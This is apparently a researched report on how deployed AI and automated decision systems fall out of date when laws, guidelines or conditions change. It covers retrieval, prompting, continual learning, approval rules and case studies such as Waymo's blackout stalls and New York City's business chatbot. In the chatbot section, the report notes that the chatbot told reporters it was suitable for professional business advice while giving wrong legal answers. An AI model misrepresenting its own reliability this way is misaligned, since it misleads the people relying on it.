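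Ordinary retrieval is bad at telling a current rule from the version it replaced. It converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and retrieves the passages closest to the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if an amendment changes a deadline from 30 days to 60, the two versions are almost equally close to any question about the deadline. It cites an earlier system, VersionRAG, that tracks how documents replace one another and answered 90% of a set of version-dependent questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

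Adding sources can make a model less accurate. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 to two search systems for medical literature. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 percentage points, and the other lowered it by 3.2. In one failure they examined, the model found the right guideline but still answered wrongly, which they attributed to conflicting documents from a web search.

#### Misread dates

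Even when the model has the right document, it must work out whether the rule applies on the date in question. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 rules that officials had replaced on known dates. They showed four models each old document twice, with identical questions and answer options. The prompt gave a current date before the replacement in one version and after it in the other, so the right answer changed.

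Giving the models only the dates made little difference, and they often followed the old document whether or not it still applied. When the researchers added a statement of when the document had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 cases, or in all 50 when the statement was formatted as a small table. Smaller models improved less.

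Adding a line such as "Applies to decisions made before 1 July" to an old circular is a simple fix. If the circular has only a publication date, the model has to infer how long it applied. But someone who knows about the new rule has to go back and add the line.

Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5's memory of when guidelines changed. They asked it whether it agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Its answers switched from the old recommendation to the new one at about the right time for fewer than 4% of the guidelines they tested.

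Models also make the opposite mistake and apply a new rule to an old case. Prior and colleagues wrote another 113 questions to test for this. In one, a police officer in March 2017 orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver without asking an available judge, which was unlawful until the law changed in August 2017. ChatGPT-5.2 got the outcome right on 50% of such questions from memory and 47% with web search, compared with 73% with date-filtered statutes. With web search, the models scored about 20 points higher on cases from after 2014 than on earlier ones, perhaps because search engines favour recent pages.

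#### Stored knowledge against the document

Ahmed and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 317 questions about reversed rules in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. When the models received a document with the current rule, they followed it 97 to 100% of the time instead of answering from memory.

The models were nearly as likely to follow an outdated document as a current one. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly from memory and added a single superseded document to each. In medicine, the Llama model then got 30% of these questions wrong, and the Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, had answered 83 of the medical questions correctly, but it got 74 of those wrong when given an outdated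 document.

The instruction to follow the document makes sense when an office adopts a new law, because the model's memory is out of date. But it also lets any outdated circular left in the collection override a correct answer from the model. Ranking recent documents higher helps a little. It cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but did little when dates were missing. Wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top.

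Retrieval lets a model use new rules without retraining, but its answers can still be out of date until someone updates the document collection. A public service such as New York City's business chatbot can then repeat one outdated page to everyone who asks.

### Giving the model the policy itself

If a policy is short, an organisation can skip the search and put the whole text into every prompt. It can then change the policy by editing one document, and the edit applies to the next decision.

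Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested something close to a rule change after training. They collected 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines. For each one, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, both labelled by year, and asked for an updated recommendation. The models did not have to find any of this information themselves.

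GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, recognised the direction of the change in 98.0% of cases. Its recommendation was clinically correct in 91.6% and included every important part of the revision in 77.9%. For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%. A model might get the direction right but omit part of the revision, for example by reporting that a treatment is now recommended without mentioning that it is restricted to certain patients.

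| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Qwen3-4B kept superseded guidance in only 5.9% of its answers and combined incompatible parts of the old and new versions in 4.5%. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence reduced those rates to 4.3% and 2.7%, but barely changed how often it included the whole revision. Old advice remained most often when the revision had changed the strength of a recommendation or the group of patients it covered, and least often when the recommendation was entirely new.

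The grading in the last column of the table is probably harsher than a doctor's would be. The models had to answer concisely, Qwen3-4B could write no more than 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), and scores were lower for longer recommendations. The models also saw excerpts supporting the new recommendation rather than the recommendation itself, and the excerpts may have left out details the grading required. GPT-5 did the grading, but two physicians who checked 300 answers were slightly stricter about completeness. They judged 144 of the answers incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong. The more worrying result is that GPT-5 marked one in twelve of the best model's answers clinically wrong.

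Models do better on simpler rules. In a variation on the French tax test, the software gave each model the one article it needed, in the right version, and the models found the correct figure 99.1% of the time. They had to read a number out of a provision, which is much easier than rewriting a treatment recommendation with four conditions.

#### Policies for content moderation

A content classifier can work the same way. A language model reads the platform's policy together with each post, instead of learning from thousands of labelled posts what the platform forbids. Editing the policy would have given such a classifier Facebook's exemption for breastfeeding photos, but would not have settled the unclear cases that moderators had to work out.

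The 70 reversed platform rules in the test by Ahmed and colleagues are only partly relevant here, because the models had to state the current rule but did not have to sort any posts. A classifier could state a new policy perfectly and still misjudge a borderline photo.

#### How much retraining this saves

Adding the text of a new rule to the prompt can replace retraining if the rule can be written down and depends on facts already in the file. An office could do this on the day the law takes effect, although the edited prompt might need a regulator's approval. The method also handles changes that adjusting a threshold or recalibrating cannot, because a few sentences can make a previously irrelevant fact decisive.

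A written description of a new rule does not supply missing facts, such as savings that the benefits form has no field for. It also does not give the model a new skill. If a hospital starts using a scanner whose images look unlike anything in the training data, a description of the new scanning policy will not teach the model to read them.

Using a language model can also introduce errors in cases the rule change didn't affect. Suppose one decided all 1,000 of the benefits office's daily claims and followed the supplied text 97% of the time, the lowest rate Ahmed and colleagues found. It would get 30 claims wrong each day. That is far fewer than the outdated model's 150 wrong refusals, but a line of code comparing income with 1,800 would get none wrong. The language model is more useful for claims the code can't decide, such as those from people with irregular earnings, but the clinical results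 suggest that it is also most likely to get those claims wrong.

### Models that keep learning

Continual learning would do away with fixed parameters, because the model would go on adjusting them as people used it.

As of December 2025, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that learns continually, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), which describes some partial versions. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, updates the model behind its code suggestions several times a day. Several labs have added memory features, which carry information about a user from one session to the next. Such a feature stores text for the model to read later and doesn't change its parameters, so it is closer to retrieval than to continual learning. If it stored one caseworker's note about a new income limit, a colleague's sessions might still use the old limit.

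Afdideh and colleagues (2026) still list lasting adaptation during use as an open challenge. They also see no sharp boundary between frequent retraining and continual learning. They place continual learning at the end of the spectrum where small updates accumulate and the training method limits each one to prevent the model from losing what it learned before.

That loss, known as catastrophic forgetting, matters a great deal in law because courts still apply old rules to old cases. Prior and colleagues describe two research systems designed to avoid it. ChronosLex trains a legal text classifier on successive periods in order, and predicts later cases better when combined with methods that limit forgetting. LexTempus keeps the main model frozen. When incoming legal text starts to look different, it trains a small add-on for the new period, and it later chooses among the add-ons based on the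 question's date and subject.

Both systems learn about a new statute only after it appears in their training data. For an announced change, editing a prompt is faster, because staff can do it before the first case arrives. Like a retrained model, a model that learned from the benefits office's own decisions would learn from the old model's wrong refusals.

Continual learning would also make the model harder to test. An office that tests a fixed model on Monday knows that the same model will decide claims on Friday. A model that learns from claims every day will have changed slightly by then, and the negative flips that Sheng and Lu found between releases could appear on any of those days. Someone would have to rerun the tests after every update, using reference cases with the right answers under current law. To explain a decision on appeal three months later, the office would need a stored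 copy of the model's parameters from the day of the decision.

Wilf-Townsend raises the same difficulty for regulators. An audit before release describes what a model could do at that time, but later use might add abilities or weaken safeguards. If each customer's copy learns separately, regulators could have as many models to check as there are customers.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In his example, a developer takes care to build a model that does not discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurance. An insurance agent uses it for months, and the model gradually learns to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change unintentionally and probably lacked the expertise to notice it, while the developer, who had that expertise, no longer controlled what the model was learning.

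## Legal texts and surveys on how long an update takes

The benefits office's wait of 60 working days for a corrected model was an assumption. A real wait is the total time it takes to notice the change, gather cases from after it, find out the correct answers, retrain and validate the model, obtain any approval needed, and release it. Figures exist for some of these stages, but they come from different fields, and adding them would not give a typical total.

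### The stages of the wait

An organisation should notice a legal change as soon as the legislature announces it, provided that someone connects the new law with the model. Noticing takes longer if the organisation waits for the model's results to get worse. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting fraud in business deposits, developed at the Royal Bank of Canada. One of its proposed alerts would sound when the 30-day average of an accuracy measure fell more than 5% below its baseline. If a change cut the daily figure by 10% overnight, the average would take just over 15 days to trigger the alert, on top of the time needed to learn which deposits were fraudulent.

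The time needed to gather new cases depends on how often they arise. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, simulated several update policies, including one that retrains a model once it has about 1,890 labelled cases from after the change. The benefits office receives that many applications in two days. Liou and colleagues' study included roughly 220 heart transplants a month, so collecting the same number of cases would take more than eight months. Researchers would then have to wait another year to learn whether the last patients had survived that long.

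For cheques, the correct answers arrive fairly quickly. Xu and colleagues report that a domestic cheque takes up to five business days to clear and a foreign one up to thirty. However, banks discover some frauds only after the cheque has cleared, and they never label others. In consumer credit, the wait for correct answers can last up to three years, according to Solozobov's figures.

Retraining a small model can take very little computing time. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, updating a small model that predicts flight delays took about 0.03 seconds. This is close to the minimum, because each update was a single pass over 200 flights. Even so, computing time is unlikely to explain why a simple risk score goes months without an update.

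Validation time is harder to estimate, because US bank supervisors leave the timing to each bank and published measurements are hard to find. Approval has an official target time in at least one field, medical devices. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days on 510(k) submissions, the most common route for devices to reach the US market. The 90 days exclude the time the manufacturer takes to prepare the submission and to answer the FDA's questions.

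Release can be gradual. In the simulation by Sadeghian and colleagues, a retrained model first handles a fifth of the cases, in a trial that software engineers call a canary. It then handles all of them while the old model stays in reserve. Each trial has to wait for correct answers, as the retraining did. If answers arrive after D further cases, the whole cycle takes

(D + 1,890) + (D + 1,500) + (D + 600) cases.

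In the simulation, D is 800, which gives 6,390 cases, or a little over six days' work for the benefits office. But the label delay counts three times, so if the office had to wait 90 working days for each correct answer, it would spend 270 working days waiting for labels. A year has only about 250 working days, so the model would never catch up if the income limit rose every year.

Relabelling old claims under the new limit would remove most of that wait, from the trials as well as from the retraining.

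### Changes the FDA can approve in advance

Device manufacturers can sometimes skip the approval stage when they update an AI device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for later changes in its application to market the device. The plan describes the specific changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

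StarFish Medical, a device-design firm, summarises one of the FDA's examples, in which software monitors the vital signs of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when someone becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model on new patient data to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) stays within a margin set in advance.

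If a hospital began admitting less severely ill patients to intensive care and false alarms rose, this plan would probably cover retraining on the new mix of patients. If a new clinical guideline changed the definition of instability, the alarm would have a different target, and the old sensitivity margin would no longer measure the right thing. The manufacturer would then probably need to make a new submission, because the FDA presumes one is necessary whenever a change is missing from the plan or the manufacturer cannot follow the agreed method.

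A plan therefore suits changes that somebody foresaw, and it removes only one stage of the wait. The manufacturer still has to carry out the data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedure covered in the method section. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that manufacturers using a plan have labelling and quality-system obligations.

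The FDA took more than five years to finalize its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI. According to its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), it first described such plans for AI in a discussion paper in April 2019 and issued draft guidance in April 2023. It issued the final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Manufacturers did not have to wait for the final guidance, because Congress had created the legal route in a 2022 spending bill, which the FDA considered to be in effect while its guidance was still a draft.

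### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to planned changes. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements.

An update requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

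If the benefits office's supplier planned from the start to refit the model whenever the income limit changed, the refit would probably not count as a substantial modification. Adding savings as a new input is harder to classify. The purpose would be the same, but the supplier would need to check whether the new data affected accuracy or introduced bias, and a cautious supplier might repeat the assessment.

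Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Experiments are needed to show whether people can do this. The article covers case review and system-level intervention, but it does not mention changes in the law that a system applies. It refers to anomalies and unexpected performance, but these terms do not describe a model that refuses applicants based on last year's income limit, because its designers expected it to apply that limit.

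Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime after release, following a written plan. Much of that data may come from the organisation that uses the system, which is more likely than the provider to know about a new benefits law. The provider could therefore depend on that organisation to tell it that the model is out of date. Neither article sets a deadline for an update.

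These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as benefits decisions, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported that the amending law was in force from 27 July 2026.

The transition rules may discourage private providers from updating older models, because a system already in use on the relevant date falls under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply anyway.

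### US bank guidance after April 2026

American banks have more freedom. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other two federal banking agencies jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, which many accounts still describe as current. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is unenforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

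Banks generally validate a model before its first use, but the guidance allows earlier use for "an urgent business need". In that case, sound practice is to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A bank whose model has become outdated overnight could reasonably use this exception to start using a corrected version early.

The agencies also list repairs that are quicker than redevelopment, including recalibration and an overlay, which is an adjustment to the model's output. Plain rule-based code does not count as a model unless its design rests on statistical, economic or financial theory. If a new law barred loans to a certain type of borrower, a bank could add a line of code to refuse those loans, and that line would not need model validation.

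A bank that buys its model may have fewer options, since the vendor may not share the code or data. The bank can monitor the results and apply an overlay, but it has to wait for the vendor to retrain the model.

The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of these systems. Until the agencies issue more specific guidance, a bank that edits a language model's prompt after a rule change has to rely on its own controls.

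### Whether approval is worth the wait

Checking an update protects people from faults such as the negative flips Sheng and Lu found between model versions, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A team rushing to comply with a new law has less time to find these faults.

But the old model keeps making decisions during the review. If approval takes 60 working days, the benefits office wrongly refuses 9,000 people in that time. If one update in ten is bad and the review catches every bad one, a bad update would have to cause more than 90,000 wrong decisions for the review to prevent more errors than it causes. The office decides only 90,000 claims in 90 working days.

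The old model would make 300 wrong refusals during a two-day check. On the same assumptions, the check is worth doing if a bad update would cause more than 3,000 errors, which is more plausible. The office should test its new model, but not for three months while the old one keeps wrongly refusing people.

The balance is different in medicine because a missed alarm can kill someone, whereas the office can pay a wrongly refused applicant later. A medical device's accuracy also often declines slowly. In Guo and colleagues' study, the sepsis model's accuracy declined so slowly that a few months of review would have added little harm. Long reviews are therefore easiest to defend when drift is slow and hardest after a rule changes on a set date, unless the organisation can correct the affected decisions another way while it waits.

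### How often organisations update their models

Legal texts set out what organisations may do, but there is less evidence of what they do in practice. Sadeghian and colleagues cite interviews in which people who run machine learning systems described monitoring models, referring problems to colleagues and reverting bad releases as routine. Interviews can show that these practices exist, but not how many organisations follow them or how often. Measuring that would take a survey with a known sample and clearly worded questions, and few such figures on retraining have been published.

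Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary, reports that the 2026 guidance removed the expectation of an annual review, which had given banks a rough minimum. The new guidance ties the timing of validation to the model's purpose, how often it changes and the limits of the available data. Banks can now review stable, minor models less often and concentrate on important ones, but they can also put off reviewing a model for longer. Even the annual review did not require banks to retrain their models.

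QRISK, the cardiovascular risk score, is updated every year, so a much more regular schedule than EuroSCORE's is possible. With yearly releases, the average delay between a change that arrives at a random time and the next release is six months.

A yearly schedule limits the wait for a new release, but the data in that release can still be older than its date suggests. QRISK predicts disease over the following ten years, and patients who joined the records last spring don't yet have ten-year outcomes. Statisticians can use patients with shorter follow-up, but a recent change in treatment will have had little time to affect the results.

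### Retrain, alert or roll back

Sadeghian and colleagues give rules for choosing among four responses when a deployed model starts to fail: retraining it, going back to an earlier model, alerting a person, and doing nothing.

The system monitors the model's error rate for signs of drift. If it finds any, it retrains the model only when at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels and accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. If either condition fails, it sends an alert and keeps the current model in use. A retrained model must then pass the two trials. The system restores the old model if the new one does clearly worse, if the new one does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupted. After a rollback, the system normally blocks retraining for a while.

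The researchers tested this framework on eight real data sequences and five that they had altered. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus the penalties for its actions, measured in prediction errors. The penalty for an alert was 5% of the penalty for a retraining, and the penalty for a rollback was 20%. The table gives average scores from three of the tests when the penalty for one retraining equaled one prediction error.

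| Data | Never update | Retrain on a schedule | Retrain when drift appears | Three-response framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity market, answers reversed partway through | 24,714 | 32,335 | 31,093 | 29,868 |
| Insect sensor, abrupt changes | 171,634 | 194,122 | 187,024 | 189,793 |
| Airline flights, subtly corrupted inputs | 291,741 | 324,879 | 327,337 | 301,518 |

The electricity test most closely resembles a change in the law, because the inputs stayed the same while the correct answers flipped. The framework achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that scheduled retraining did.

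Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted that their framework would generally beat the simpler policies, but they report that it did not. With retraining weighted this lightly against errors, one of the two simple retraining policies had the best average score on every dataset. The framework did better when the weight was high. On four datasets it beat all three alternatives in the table, but only within a range of weights. The range began at between 41 and 237 errors per retraining, depending on the dataset, and ended at between 961 and 1,984. Above that range, never updating was better.

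The benefits office's old model makes 150 errors a day, so even a retraining that costs as much as 237 errors pays for itself in under two days. Cost is therefore a poor reason to delay retraining after a rule change that affects so many people.

The cautious framework avoided some retraining that may have been unnecessary. Before the answers flipped in the electricity test, it retrained the model twice per run on average, compared with 17 times for the policy that responded to every sign of drift. The original data also drifted, so some of those 17 retrainings may have been justified.

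At the low price, removing the trials from the framework raised its score on 11 of the 13 datasets. Adding them to the policy that retrains when drift appears reduced that policy's worst fall in accuracy on only six. The researchers designed the test with corrupted flight data to show the value of rollback. The framework did restore old models in that test, but it scored below both retraining policies in all 30 runs.

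This counts against long trials, but the scoring favours speed because it treats every error as equally serious. A model that occasionally did something disastrous would score no worse than one that made the same number of trivial mistakes, which a medical regulator could not accept.

After a policy change, trials also have the same weakness as Akhtyamov's release test. If the recorded answers still follow the old rule, the system will restore the outdated model.

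The experiment also cannot show how useful alerts are, because nobody in the simulation responds to them. A version that could only send alerts made the same predictions as one that never updated, and in the electricity test it scored two points lower because each alert carried a penalty. That penalty was a twentieth of the penalty for an error, so a person who corrected a single decision would have offset 20 alerts.

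## Case reports of what staff did while a model was out of date

Reports on five incidents describe what people did when a system no longer fit its circumstances. Three incidents began when working conditions changed, two because of the COVID-19 pandemic and one because of a power cut. In the other two, public rules changed when New York raised its minimum wage and when the United States resumed eligibility checks for public health insurance.

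### Sepsis alerts in early 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score is high enough. When COVID-19 reached American hospitals, they cancelled elective surgery and began admitting people with the new disease, so their patients were sicker on average. This shift came from both a policy change (the cancellations) and the virus itself.

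*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, at most one per patient per day. The figures are daily totals for all 24 hospitals.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
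| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The fall in patients explains less than half of the rise from 9% to 21% in the share of patients with alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have covered only 14% of those who remained. The additional 410 alerts a day came from patients with high scores, either because they were very ill or because the model scored COVID-19 as if it were sepsis.

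Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues do not say who made the decision or what evidence they considered. Across the 24 hospitals, the number of alerts began rising about two weeks after the first case. If Michigan followed the same pattern, its staff received the extra alerts for two weeks at most.

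Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the pause helped patients. Many of the extra alerts may have been right, since more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response, because many hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections. The pause spared nurses the interruptions but also removed any warning the model would have given about patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis.

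### Card fraud when shopping moved online

FICO, an American credit-scoring company, sells software that helps about 9,000 financial institutions detect card fraud. Its account of the pandemic appears in *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans*, a Reuters report that the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo republished.

The software gives each payment a score from 1 to 999, and a higher score means fraud is more likely. Online purchases had been fraudulent more often than purchases in shops. When lockdowns moved shopping online, scores rose, and the software flagged millions of legitimate payments for refusal.

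FICO's monitoring software detected the surge in online purchases and alerted a team of 20 analysts. Monitoring the inputs worked here because the mix of payments had changed. Scott Zoldi, FICO's chief analytics officer, said habits were changing too fast for the company to rewrite the model. Instead, FICO advised its US clients to review and reject only payments that scored above 900, up from 850.

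According to Zoldi, the new threshold meant clients no longer had to review 67% of the legitimate payments that scored above the old one. A bank with 3,000 such payments a day would still have stopped about 1,000 of them. The change was also crude because it applied equally to purchases in shops, although the lockdowns had given no reason for those scores to be inflated. A shop payment with a stolen card could score 870 and now pass.

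Zoldi also said that in the first six months of the pandemic, clients detected 25% more of all US card fraud than expected, and 60% more in the United Kingdom. The higher threshold cannot have directly caused this increase, because every payment scoring above 900 also scores above 850. Reviewers may have caught more of the real fraud because they had fewer false alarms to check, or something else may have changed at the same time. The article does not explain how FICO calculated the expected figure.

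FICO says consumers faced few refusals, but it gives no number and does not say how long the analysts took. I think its account is a plausible description of a good repair, but weak evidence of how well the repair worked.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, including on streets where Waymo was running driverless taxis.

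Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road until somebody answered.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The escalation rule had therefore gone out of date, but the cars may have been able to cross the intersections without help. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the software in the cars.

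Waymo (2026) reports having about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, which may be enough when cars get into difficulty at different times. In a power cut, they all get into difficulty at once, and there are too few agents to review them. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some of the taxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. Agents who handle each car separately may struggle to do that.

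The city's emergency dispatchers noticed the problem almost immediately. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, said her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026).

The dispatchers could see the blocked streets, but only Waymo could stop the service. Waymo writes that it paused service as the outage continued and officials were urging people to stay off the roads. Lightsource emphasizes the mayor's role, reporting that Daniel Lurie phoned a Waymo chief executive that Saturday and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets. The company instructed the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves. The disruption lasted overnight and into the next day.

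By 23 December, Waymo was sending its whole fleet a software update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less hesitation and fewer requests for human help. The company later told city supervisors that it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but it would not say by how much.

Besides causing traffic jams, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but that would be half of Waymo's national fleet, so the figure probably counts stops, and one car can stop many times. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation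 by the magazine Fast Company, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed emergency vehicles. The representative, speaking at a state regulator's conference in January, declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets.

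The company had more warning of a storm in November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes how Waymo tracked the weather, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service around 11 a.m., although at least two cars still got stuck on flooded streets. A forecast storm resembles a new law more than a power cut does, because the people in charge know roughly when it will arrive.

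### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules, promising trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. The city's minimum wage rose from $15 an hour to $16 in 2024, but that April the chatbot was still giving it as $15, according to *New York City defends AI chatbot*, a Reuters report reprinted by Lincoln Daily News.

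Most of the chatbot's other known errors had nothing to do with recent changes. Its answers wrongly allowed shops to refuse cash, which the city council had banned in 2020. They also allowed landlords to turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions, according to Quartz. Retraining lag can't explain an error about a law that old. Even the minimum wage error may have had another cause, since the model could have had access to the right page and misused it. The case is better evidence of how a city responds to a faulty system than of what caused the faults.

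On 29 March 2024, The Markup published an investigation that found errors in the answers given by New York City's AI chatbot. According to its follow-up article, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), Mayor Eric Adams said he had handed the story to the team and told them to fix the problems, but he kept the chatbot online. The city put a more prominent warning on the page, telling users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice.

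This amounts to case review by the public. A shopkeeper who follows the warning has to look up the minimum wage on another page, which the chatbot was supposed to make unnecessary. The warning also didn't reach everyone. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it replied yes.

A day after the Reuters report, Entrepreneur tried some of the questions that The Markup had publicised. Several answers were now right, but the chatbot still gave the minimum wage as $15. City staff may have corrected the published examples without looking for other errors of the same kind. The chatbot could also give different answers to the same question, so one right answer in a retest was weak evidence of a correction. The Markup twice entered a question about withholding rent that a lawyer had posted online, and both answers differed drastically from the one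 the lawyer had received.

Adding a sentence to the prompt stating the new minimum wage would probably have fixed that error the same day, because language models reliably follow short rules in their prompts.

Broader oversight was slow. At a council hearing in October 2024, a city official cited improvements but referred questions about accuracy and testing to the team responsible (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024). In December 2025, the New York City Comptroller (2025) published an audit of the website that included the chatbot and found that the chatbot did not consistently give accurate or reliable information. The agency in charge disagreed with every recommendation and made no changes in response.

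Mayor Zohran Mamdani's new administration took the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first report. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) traces the decision to a member of his transition team, who had seen the press coverage and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city might have kept it online longer if it had not faced a budget gap.

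Nobody has counted how many people acted on the model's answers. An employer who relied on the old minimum wage would have underpaid a full-time worker by $40 a week.

### Medicaid renewals in 2023

Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, and a related programme, CHIP, covers children in families that earn somewhat more. States normally check once a year whether each member still qualifies. According to Healthcare Brew's *Roughly 500,000 people allowed to keep Medicaid coverage following state errors* (2023), the federal government paused these checks in March 2020 so that nobody would lose insurance during the pandemic, and lifted the pause in April 2023. States then had three years of renewals to catch up on.

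A state must first try to renew each person's coverage using data it already holds, such as wage records. If the data isn't enough, it sends a form. For example, a parent and child might have a household income of 190% of the federal poverty line in a state that covers children up to 255%. In most states the limit for adults like this parent is 133% or lower. The records show that the child qualifies, so the state should renew the child's coverage and ask only for information about the parent.

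Some states' systems tested eligibility for the household as a unit. They sent each family one form covering everyone, and if the family did not return it, they ended the child's coverage along with the parent's. These systems followed rules written by programmers and had no parameters learned from past cases.

States were already required to judge each person individually. *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to the states from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, calls the renewal regulations longstanding. So the fault existed before April 2023, and the policy change exposed it. While the pause was in force, a wrong result could not cause anyone to lose their insurance, and state officials had little reason to look for one. The gap at the benefits office was different, because the system there was right until the law changed,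 but the effect on a family is the same.

CMS sent the letter on 30 August, about five months after the checks resumed. It ordered states with the fault to stop ending coverage for the people affected, restore their coverage from the date it ended, and repair their systems. By 21 September, 30 states (including Washington, DC) had reported the problem, and nearly 500,000 people were due to regain coverage, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). HFMA, a healthcare finance association, reports that Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated more than 100,000 such people.

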